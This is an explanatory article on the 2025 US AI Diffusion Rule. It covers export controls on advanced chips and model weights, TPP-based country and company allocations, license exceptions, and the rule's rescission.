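# The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule and its joint controls on model weights and compute

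## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and what did it build on?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation covering the chips that advanced AI systems run on and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls on goods and technology with civil and military uses, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), expanded existing controls on advanced chips and added a new control on the weights of certain closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. It would have given most countries a limited allocation of computing power for 2025 to 2027. BIS never enforced these requirements. In May 2025, under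 President Trump, it announced that it would drop the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed most of the text from the regulations.

### How a US export control works

The legal basis for the AI Diffusion Rule is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the act lets Commerce keep a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and require licenses for their export, reexport or in-country transfer. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the user or the use within one foreign country. The controls can therefore still apply after an item's first sale. BIS sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the AI Diffusion Rule amended.

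Every entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the kind of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced computing chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The rule created ECCN 4E091 for model weights, which BIS classified as computer technology.

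Whether an exporter needs a license for an item on the list depends on the item and its destination, and sometimes on the buyer or the intended use. When the regulations require a license, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a stated policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial means that BIS will refuse unless it finds a reason to approve, which for most applicants is close to a ban. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule set a worldwide license requirement, with a presumption of approval up to a cap for many countries and a presumption of denial for the more sensitive ones.

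A worldwide license requirement sounds more severe than this one was, because of the license exceptions. A license exception is a standing permission to export a controlled item without applying, so long as the exporter meets stated conditions. The rule added three for chips, which another law firm's client alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), lays out:

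- Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) covered buyers located and headquartered in the partner countries, which were the United States and 18 other destinations, among them Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Morrison Foerster's lawyers concluded that these destinations faced "effectively no export restrictions", though buyers had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders without permission.
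- Low Processing Performance (LPP) let a buyer outside the arms-embargoed destinations receive a small quantity of chips each year.
- Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) let private firms outside those destinations receive chips in order to develop, produce or store them, which kept the supply chain running.

Most of the world's leading chips are made in Taiwan, so a control that applied only to exports from the United States would have missed them. BIS covers them through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to items made abroad with US technology or equipment. The regulatory text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sets two tests. First, the item must fall under one of the listed ECCNs and be made in one of two ways: either as the direct product of listed US software or technology, or by a plant that is itself such a product or has a major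 component that is. The second test is the item's destination, which the AI Diffusion Rule set to anywhere in the world for chips.

It then added a parallel rule for weights, in which the "plant" was in effect a data center. If a developer outside the United States trained a model on controlled chips, and the model met the description in ECCN 4E091, its weights came under the EAR too. This rule depended on the earlier one for chips, which brought foreign-made chips under the EAR because American tools had helped to make them.

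### Weights, training and the measurement of chips

RAND, a US policy research institute, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. During training, software runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the output improves. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of linked chips running for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to get output. Answering one user's question takes only a small part of a data center, but a service with millions of users may need a very large data center.

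Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Export law developed around physical goods shipped through ports, but someone can send a copy of the weights abroad and keep the original.

For chips, the regulations use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The calculation takes the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second and multiplies it by the bit length of those operations, that is, by how many binary digits each number has. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models when BIS drafted the rule, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

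989 × 16 = 15,824

The score multiplies a chip's speed by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 15,832 (1,979 times 8). Its 16-bit speed is roughly half that, so its 16-bit score is about the same. BIS counts a chip's speed on ordinary, "dense" calculations, not the doubled figure that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros.

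Since TPP scores add up, BIS could limit total computing power and let buyers choose which chips to buy within that limit. An H100 scores 15,824 TPP, so dividing a limit by that number converts it into H100s. The yearly allowance under the LPP exception was 26.9 million TPP, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. That is almost exactly the number of H100s the allowance covers, so the "advanced chip" in the official estimates was evidently the H100. Newer chips use up an allowance faster. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000 TPP, so the same allowance covers about 750 of them.

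TPP measures how fast a chip can work. The other quantity in the rule, training compute, is the total number of operations used to train a model, regardless of how long they took or what hardware ran them.

### The controls of 2022 to 2024

The rule's chip controls extended a series that began with restrictions on exports to China. On 7 October 2022, BIS added ECCN 3A090 to its control list and required a license to send the chips it described to China. The entry covered chips that met both a threshold for processing power (4,800, on the measure that later became TPP) and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with connections slow enough to fall below the second threshold, and continued selling to China.

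BIS closed that route in October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and relied on TPP and "performance density", which divides TPP by the area of the chip in order to cover small chips that a buyer could combine. BIS also extended the license requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which list countries that raise national security concerns, raise missile technology concerns, or face a US arms embargo. These groups include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as well as China. The requirement also applied when a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country took delivery elsewhere, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by having chips shipped to a subsidiary in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the changes since 2022 as an expansion "in fits and starts", aimed at limiting the computing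 power that Chinese companies could get for frontier models.

Because license requirements now covered more countries, a data center operator in the Gulf could need a license for every order even if its customers were ordinary. In a rule that took effect on 2 October 2024, BIS therefore opened its validated end user (VEU) program to data centers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, once an operator met strict requirements for physical and cyber security, US exporters could ship to it under one general authorization instead of many individual licenses. The AI Diffusion Rule also offered access to chips in return for security, and it split the program into a universal kind for firms from partner countries and a national kind that BIS would approve country by country.

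The controls on model weights had less precedent than those on compute, since no earlier export rule had singled out weights. BIS took the threshold for them from President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order did not restrict sending models abroad. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a week after the AI Diffusion Rule had made the same figure a threshold for export licenses. Ten thousand H100s running at their full rated speed would need 117 days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs get perhaps 40 percent of the rated speed, so the job would take closer to ten months.

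### The gap that BIS wanted to close

By the end of 2024, an American exporter needed a license to ship H100s to China and several dozen other countries, but not to much of the rest of the world. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil all fell outside the three country groups. A company in one of them could order ten thousand H100s without anyone applying for a license, and BIS would have had no licensing record of where the chips went. BIS added license requirements for these five countries in November 2026, citing the risk of diversion.

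Besides smuggling such chips, Chinese companies could legally use them remotely. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. BIS considered it an export to ship hardware, send code abroad or offer it there for download, but not to let a foreign customer use software on a remote server without being able to download it. A Chinese company that could not lawfully import an H100 could therefore rent time on one in a third country. The AI Diffusion Rule addressed this by limiting where large clusters of chips could go and controlling the most powerful models trained on them, without declaring remote access in general to be an export.

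Model weights were the larger gap, since no entry on the control list covered them. The chip controls did not apply when a US developer copied a closed model to a server overseas, even though training the model might have used more computing power than those controls had kept from any single buyer.

The rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains why BIS thought the spread of advanced AI was dangerous. It cites the US intelligence community's threat assessment of February 2024, which held that AI models could support advanced military applications and offensive cyber operations, assist mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction. One example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives an amateur protocols and help with troubleshooting. The preamble also credits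 AI with large benefits in health care, education and other fields, provided that "validated entities operating under secure conditions" hold the models. Most of the dangers concern what models might enable as they improve, so BIS was asking exporters to accept immediate costs to prevent harms it mainly expected later. BIS was open about the rule's global scope. Its guidance page for companies, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), describes the worry as the "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest clusters, and names no country as the source.

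### Dates

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a regulation into legal effect before taking public comments. The rule could therefore be in force for four months before anyone had to comply with its new requirements.

- 13 January 2025: BIS releases the rule, which takes effect the same day.
- 15 January 2025: The rule appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and the comment period opens.
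- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the rule and tells its enforcement officials not to apply it.
- 15 May 2025: The general compliance date passes without effect. (A few of the security requirements for data centers had a later date, 15 January 2026.)
- 19 November 2026: A new interim final rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including ECCN 4E091.

The rule had an unusual legal status for the eighteen months between the last two dates. A mid-year review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations but was not being enforced. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that the older license requirements continued to apply.

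According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies then began to write "super intelligence", or SI, in official documents. The press release for the November rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but the press release uses it for the same hardware that BIS had called AI chips a year earlier. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies were still writing AI.

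## How did the rule limit chips by country and by company?

The chip controls started with a license requirement for chips in ECCN 3A090.a, and computers containing them, to every destination, including Canada and Britain. The entry covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The H100 is far above these thresholds. For the less powerful chips in 3A090.b, BIS kept the older requirement, which applied only to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The new requirement did not cover Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for China, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that the H20 did not count against any country's limit either.

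BIS also extended an existing license exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, to nearly the whole world. The exception covers controlled chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centers, so a shop in Warsaw could still have imported top-end gaming cards without a license. How the rule treated an order for data center chips depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company was headquartered.

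### The three groups of countries

BIS exempted the United States and 18 partner destinations from country limits. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to the preamble in FR Tracker, these were places whose governments had acted to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and where firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security interests of the United States and its allies.

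Several NATO members were missing from the list, including Poland, the three Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) infers that countries were also unofficially judged on whether their re-export controls and enforcement matched American ones. The first of BIS's published criteria is nearly the same, so this test may have been more official than the paper suggests.

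BIS kept its strictest policy, a presumption of denial, for the arms-embargoed destinations (Country Group D:5 and Macau) and for companies headquartered in them, wherever the chips were going. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub, a trade law website, lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in D:5, but also Haiti, Lebanon and the Central African Republic. US arms embargoes determine which countries are in the group, and many of those embargoes have nothing to do with computing.

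More than a hundred other countries were capped countries. India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in this group, and so was Yemen.

Applications to send chips to a partner country got a presumption of approval, but most buyers there would never have applied, since License Exception AIA covered any buyer both located and headquartered in the group. AIA required a one-time certification, in which the buyer also agreed not to rent outsiders the computing power to train a model controlled under ECCN 4E091. The exporter had to send BIS the certification only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, so BIS would not have been told about an ordinary purchase by a German university, for example.

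The table shows how headquarters and location combined. Chips going to an arms-embargoed destination faced a presumption of denial whoever bought them.

| Buyer's ultimate headquarters | Chips going to a partner country | Chips going to a capped country |
|---|---|---|
| Partner country | No license needed (AIA) | No license for small orders (LPP); UVEU status; otherwise a license |
| Capped country | No license for small orders (LPP); NVEU status; otherwise a license | No license for small orders (LPP); NVEU status; otherwise a license within the country allocation |
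| Arms-embargoed destination | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

A company headquartered in India could not use AIA for a data center in Frankfurt, although a German competitor in the same city could. For larger orders, the Indian company would have needed a license or NVEU status. A US company ordering chips for Mumbai had a presumption of approval because its headquarters were in the United States.

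The rule was poorly drafted for these mixed cases. In the regulatory text archived by AGORA, one paragraph gives a presumption of approval to orders going to a partner country or to a company headquartered in one. The next paragraph applies the country allocation to orders going to a capped country or to a company headquartered in one. The Indian company in Frankfurt and the US company in Mumbai each fit both paragraphs. In the preamble, BIS tied the allocation to the buyer's headquarters alone, which exempts the US company from the allocation but leaves the Indian company under both paragraphs.

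### The country allocation

BIS gave each capped country an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Harithas puts the cost of that many H100s at roughly $1.25 billion. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its allocation, and then apply a "policy of denial", which is stricter than a presumption of denial. The allocation covered all three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had no further allocation until 2028. BIS set no allocations for later years and said it would review the allocations annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

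Every capped country got the same allocation of 50,000 H100s, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts it. India has about 1.4 billion people and the Solomon Islands have fewer than a million. The allocation was far more than anyone in most small countries would have ordered. It was also enough for the Indian government's own plans. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000...*, an analysis for India's Takshashila Institution, report that the national AI program aimed to deploy 10,000 to 18,000 processors. The allocation mattered more to countries planning large data center industries, such as Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

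A government could as much as double its allocation by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The doubled allocation was 1.58 billion TPP, or roughly 100,000 high-end chips according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. According to the Biden White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these agreements would align the two countries' efforts on export control, clean energy and technology security. BIS planned to list the signatory governments in a supplement to the regulations, and that list was empty when it issued the rule. Rhodium Group notes that the rule had no procedure for a capped country to become a partner.

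The country cap of 790 million TPP covered fewer chips as chips became more powerful, but the total computing power it allowed stayed the same. Harithas, who describes the caps as shrinking, calculates that it covered only 21,987 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,192 of its GB300s. By the TPP measure, 13,192 GB300s have as much computing power as 50,000 H100s. A capped country still stood to fall behind the leading developers, because their clusters would keep growing while its allocation stayed fixed.

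A single cluster of 50,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of rated speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS wrote that its licensing policy would let buyers in capped countries develop any model "short of the frontier". That was a fair description if several buyers shared the allocation or if the frontier soon moved well beyond 10^26, but not if a country put all its chips into one data center in the first year.

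### What counted toward the allocation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted chips when it licensed them. According to its guidance page, counting began on 13 January 2025. The page links to a public dashboard, last updated on 10 February 2025, that shows the amounts licensed to each country. Sahu and Rao describe the system as first come, first served. To stop companies from reserving a share they might never use, BIS required each application to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, which could be conditional on the license. Licenses would generally cover only the quantity in the order and last one year.

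The allocation limited the chips a country could have in place at a given time. A chip that broke, got lost, moved elsewhere or went to a new owner no longer counted toward the limit, and the country could replace it.

A good deal did not count at all:

- chips exported before 2025
- small orders under License Exception LPP
- chips in factories and warehouses under License Exception ACM
- chips going to validated end users of either kind

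The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of an imaginary "company ABC". While ABC has no validated end user (VEU) authorization, every chip that BIS licenses to it counts against the host country's allocation. Once ABC becomes a National VEU, it no longer needs licenses, and its chips count against its own allocation instead. A country whose largest operators gained VEU status early could therefore have kept most of its 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for everyone else.

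### Small orders and factories

Each buyer had its own yearly allowance under License Exception LPP of 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. The White House said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were below this size, and named universities, medical institutions and research organizations as typical buyers. BIS said the allowance was well below what training the most advanced models required. Indeed, 1,700 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would need almost five years to perform 10^26 operations.

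The conditions made it harder to combine many small orders into a large one. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a company's subsidiaries shared one allowance. Shipments had to go directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it was still within its annual limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. The exporter also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

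However, the rule did not limit the number of separate buyers in a country. Thirty unrelated companies, each buying its full allowance, would together have received slightly more in one year than the country's three-year allocation.

License Exception ACM covered chips sent to factories that assemble and test electronics. In a country such as Malaysia, which exports these goods, a server factory might handle far more chips in a year than the country's allocation. The exception applied if the finished goods were for customers outside the arms-embargoed destinations and the firm did not use the chips to train AI models. Exporters had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving each facility and update those records at least every six months. Companies that a foreign government owned or controlled could not use the exception.

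### National validated end users

A company that wanted more chips than the country allocation could supply had to become a national validated end user. The status was open to companies headquartered anywhere outside the arms-embargoed destinations. Each NVEU got its own limit in each country where BIS approved it, and the limit rose over time:

| Period | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | H100s |
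|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Dividing each TPP figure by 15,825, one more than an H100's score, gives exactly the round number in the last column. BIS evidently chose the number of H100s first and then converted it to TPP. As with the country allocation, each figure is the total a company could have installed at that time, including what it already had.

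BIS set the schedule by estimating how large a cluster the most advanced models would need, then keeping the limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind. It expected the leading developers to need about 320,000 H100s in a cluster by early 2026. According to Sahu and Rao, the largest publicly known cluster when they wrote was xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s. A single approved Indian company could eventually have owned more than three times as many.

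To be approved, an applicant had to meet security conditions and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies in arms-embargoed destinations. Harithas expected this to be difficult and expensive, because many data centers in capped countries had bought Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap. An applicant also had to list its current and potential customers. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would review the application.

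The regulatory text in AGORA is unclear about whether the applicant's government also had to sign an agreement. One part states that the United States "may" seek government assurances before approving an NVEU, while another makes companies from capped countries eligible only if an arrangement exists. Sahu and Rao thought approval without such an arrangement was implausible in practice because a single company would receive so much computing power.

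### Universal validated end users

A company from a partner country with universal status (a UVEU) could use a single authorization to build data centers anywhere except in arms-embargoed destinations. BIS limited how a UVEU could distribute its total AI computing power, but did not allot it a fixed number of chips. This total was the combined TPP of all 3A090.a-level chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. A UVEU could place at most 25 percent of the total outside partner countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A UVEU headquartered in the United States could place at most 50 percent outside the United States.

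For a US company with computing power equal to one million H100s, the limits work out as follows:

- at least 500,000 in the United States
- at most 250,000 in all capped countries together
- at most 70,000 in any one capped country

The company would need at least four capped countries to place its full 250,000 chips, since three countries at 70,000 each take only 210,000. It could put another 250,000 in the 18 foreign partners. A Japanese company of the same size would have the same limits of 250,000 across all capped countries and 70,000 in any one of them, but it would not have to keep half its chips in Japan.

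Because these limits were shares of a company's worldwide total, they favored large companies. With a 7 percent limit per capped country, a company needed about 1.43 million H100s in total to put 100,000 in one of them. A cloud company with 20,000 could place only 1,400 in any one capped country, fewer than an ordinary buyer could import there each year under LPP. The White House expected the 7 percent share to amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". A company would have needed nearly 2.9 million to place even 200,000 in one country, so the estimate makes more sense for several countries or companies combined.

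Harithas cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that over half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States, and over three quarters was in the United States and its partners. The ratios therefore roughly matched what the industry as a whole had already built. They would mainly have constrained a company that planned to put an unusually large share of its capacity abroad, especially in a single capped country.

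### Three orders

Under the rule, a university in Brazil could order 500 H100s without a license. The order would come to 7.9 million TPP, less than a third of the annual LPP allowance, so it would need no license and would not count against Brazil's allocation. The university would certify that it was within its limit and buy directly from an exporter. If all 500 chips went in one shipment, the exporter would notify BIS first. Five hundred B200s, at about 18 million TPP, would also fit within the allowance, but 500 GB300s would come to almost 30 million, so the university would have to cut the order to about 450 or apply for a license.

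The answer would be less certain for a university in Vietnam. The text of LPP excludes only the arms-embargoed group, but a separate section of the regulations lists the only exceptions exporters can use for controlled chips going to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, and BIS did not add LPP to that list. Read literally, the regulations would have denied the exception to buyers in Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The omission was probably a drafting mistake, since the preamble describes LPP as available everywhere outside the arms-embargoed group.

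Suppose a cloud company headquartered in a capped country wants 100,000 H100s for a data center at home. That is 1,582.4 million TPP, about 59 times the LPP allowance and just over twice the country allocation. Government assurances would double the allocation, but the order would still exceed it by about 150 chips, even if no one else had used any of it. The company therefore needs NVEU status, and the schedule first allows 100,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025. An order for 100,000 B200s, at about 3.6 billion TPP, would not fit until the last quarter of 2026. To expand into a neighboring country, the company would need another NVEU authorization, which would come with another full limit.

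A US cloud company with one million H100s wants to build in the same country. As a UVEU, it can install up to 70,000 there without affecting the country allocation or the local company's NVEU limit. It must notify BIS 180 days before the first chips go to the new data center and report its chips to the government twice a year. Local customers can rent the computing power to run AI models, but the company may not train a model controlled under ECCN 4E091 there without BIS's permission.

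The US company could also build without UVEU status by applying for ordinary licenses. Its applications would have a presumption of approval, but judging by the company ABC example, its chips would count against the host country's allocation. A large American data center could use up the allocation that local firms depended on, so the host government would have had good reason to want its foreign investors to become UVEUs.

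Suppose that in 2027 the country has used its basic allocation and hosts two NVEUs at their limits, along with three US cloud companies that each have a million H100s and have installed 7 percent of them there:

50,000 + (2 × 320,000) + (3 × 70,000) = 900,000 H100s

Those 900,000 chips are 18 times the country allocation of 50,000, not counting small orders. Sahu and Rao made the same point about India, where the 50,000-chip limit applied to only one of several routes. BIS set no ceiling on the total number of chips in a capped country, but nearly all of the 900,000 would have depended on BIS approving the companies that owned them.

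## Which model weights did the rule control?

The rule controlled weights according to which model they came from and who would receive them. BIS limited chips by quantity, but a quantity limit makes no sense for weights because anyone with one copy can make more.

The control-list entry that BIS published in the Federal Register, ECCN 4E091, covers the "parameters" (weights) of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Two notes exempt a model if its developer has published the weights, or if training it took less computing than would be needed to match the best published model. The entry doesn't cover a model's architecture or supporting code. Outsiders can often find these in public documents or reverse-engineer them, but the code produces meaningless output without trained weights.

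BIS set the threshold just above the models that had already spread. Companies were storing the weights of smaller models on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models, so BIS thought controlling them would be ineffective. It expected the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, to "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten US national security.

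### Counting the operations

In training, a model processes each piece of data in a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. BIS counted two operations per parameter for the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four for the backward pass. For N parameters and D pieces of data:

operations = 6 × N × D

BIS's example is a network with a single layer, but researchers use the same formula to estimate the training compute of large language models, with D as the number of tokens (words or parts of words). For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. With 42 trillion tokens, the total would be just over.

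Training after the main run also counted, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. A developer therefore could not have escaped the control by stopping the main run early and doing the rest as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. BIS excluded only collecting and curating the training data.

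### Models built from other models

A developer can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. This gives the small model much of the larger one's ability with far fewer operations. Under BIS's counting rule for distillation, if more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training that other model.

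Suppose a company trained a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then used its output to train a smaller closed model with 2 × 10^25. Neither would reach the threshold alone. If the larger model's output accounted for 11 percent of the smaller one's training, the smaller model's count would rise to at least 1.1 × 10^26 and its weights would need a license. At 9 percent, the count would stay at 2 × 10^25, so the company could have avoided the license by keeping the share just below the limit. A company distilling a competitor's model through a paid service would have had trouble calculating its count, since it would rarely know how many operations the competitor had used.

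BIS was more lenient toward models built on published weights. If someone trained such a model further and kept the result private, it needed no license as long as the extra training took no more than the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of the number needed to match the best published model. The two amounts are equal when that number is 10^26, so the allowance would have grown only once the number passed 10^26. (The preamble gives the first amount as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself gives 2.5 × 10^25.) A model that exceeded the allowance needed a license only if its total count, including the original training, reached 10^26.

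These provisions would have mattered to American companies in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding startup Cursor used Kimi, the open-weight model family from China's Moonshot AI, to help build its agent Composer 2. If Cursor started from Kimi's weights, it could have kept its version private and exported it freely within the allowance. Thinking Machines, another US startup, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. Because Kimi's weights are public, Thinking Machines would not have had to count the operations Moonshot used to train Kimi.

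### Who could receive controlled weights

An exporter needed a license to send controlled weights anywhere in the world, unless License Exception AIA applied. For weights, AIA depended on where the recipient was headquartered. According to the text in AGORA, a company headquartered in a partner country could receive them anywhere outside the arms-embargoed destinations if it stored them in a facility that met certain security standards.

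This was broader than AIA for chips, which also required the buyer to be located in a partner country. A US developer could put its newest model on a server in Mumbai without a license, while the chips in that server needed a license or another authorization.

Companies headquartered anywhere else faced a presumption of denial, whether they were a Swiss bank, an Indian software company or a Chinese laboratory. BIS gave them no small yearly allowance and no country allocation, and opening an office in Frankfurt would not have helped the Indian company. BIS reasoned that a single diversion could do extreme harm, for instance by giving a terrorist organization permanent use of all the model's capabilities, and that once a copy had leaked, it would be difficult to stop others from spreading it.

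The preamble is inconsistent about the licensing policy for partner countries. In one passage BIS applies the presumption of denial to "every license application" for these weights, and in another it promises a presumption of approval for partner destinations. The regulation applies a presumption of denial only to recipients headquartered outside the partner countries.

The Swiss bank could still have used the model through an application or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers, because BIS placed no new restrictions on such access. The bank would have lost the option of running the model on its own machines, where it could keep its data in-house and modify the weights. In a public comment on the rule, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that only the global diffusion of models lets American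 companies collect usage data on the scale their research needs. But API access largely meets that need, because a developer serving foreign customers from its own servers can collect more usage data than one that hands over a copy of the model.

Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a strict rule would have required licenses for much of their staff. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in partner countries, whatever the employee's nationality. For example, an Indian engineer on the permanent staff of a California developer could work with the weights. The exemption did not cover short-term contractors or employees of an Indian company's California subsidiary.

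### Models trained outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule for weights extended these controls to closed models trained abroad on controlled chips, regardless of where the developer was headquartered or whether any American had worked on them. BIS justified this by saying that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology.

If a French company trains a closed model in Paris on H100s, using 2 × 10^26 operations, the weights come under the EAR as soon as they exist. The company can send them to a Japanese customer or to its own branch in Brazil under AIA, if the storage is secure enough. It needs a license from BIS to give a copy to a Brazilian bank, and BIS will presume that it should deny the application. It would need the same license to give the weights to an Indian company's subsidiary in Paris, since the EAR also covers transfers within a country.

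Further work on other hardware would not have removed the model from the control. BIS specified that the control continued after fine-tuning or quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer digits. A developer could have avoided the control by training from the start on chips not subject to the EAR, but few of those were suitable for a training run of that size.

### Why published weights were exempt

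The rule did not control published model weights, because the EAR generally does not control published technology. An American developer needed a license to send a frontier model's unpublished weights to a bank in Brazil, but could publish the same weights online without one. BIS explained in the preamble why it kept this principle for AI.

BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because the open models had been trained with less computing power and partly because developers of closed models kept their best algorithms secret. Small research groups used open weights to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them, and governments could examine them for risks. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the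 risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

That judgment depended on open models staying well behind, and it looks weaker after 2026. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in its collection *Open-weight models* that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Moonshot reduced its next model's ability to write such attacks before releasing the weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The exemption left such precautions up to the developer.

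### A threshold that could rise

The second exemption followed from the first. A hostile government gains nothing by stealing a model if it can download a more powerful one, so BIS exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one. The threshold for needing a license would therefore rise as open models improved.

The preamble and the regulation define this exemption differently. In the preamble, BIS exempts closed models that are "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model. The regulation exempts a closed model if it was trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to produce a model as capable as the best published one. Capability is measured by an aggregate score on widely used benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. BIS added that the threshold number of operations could rise but should not fall as algorithms improved.

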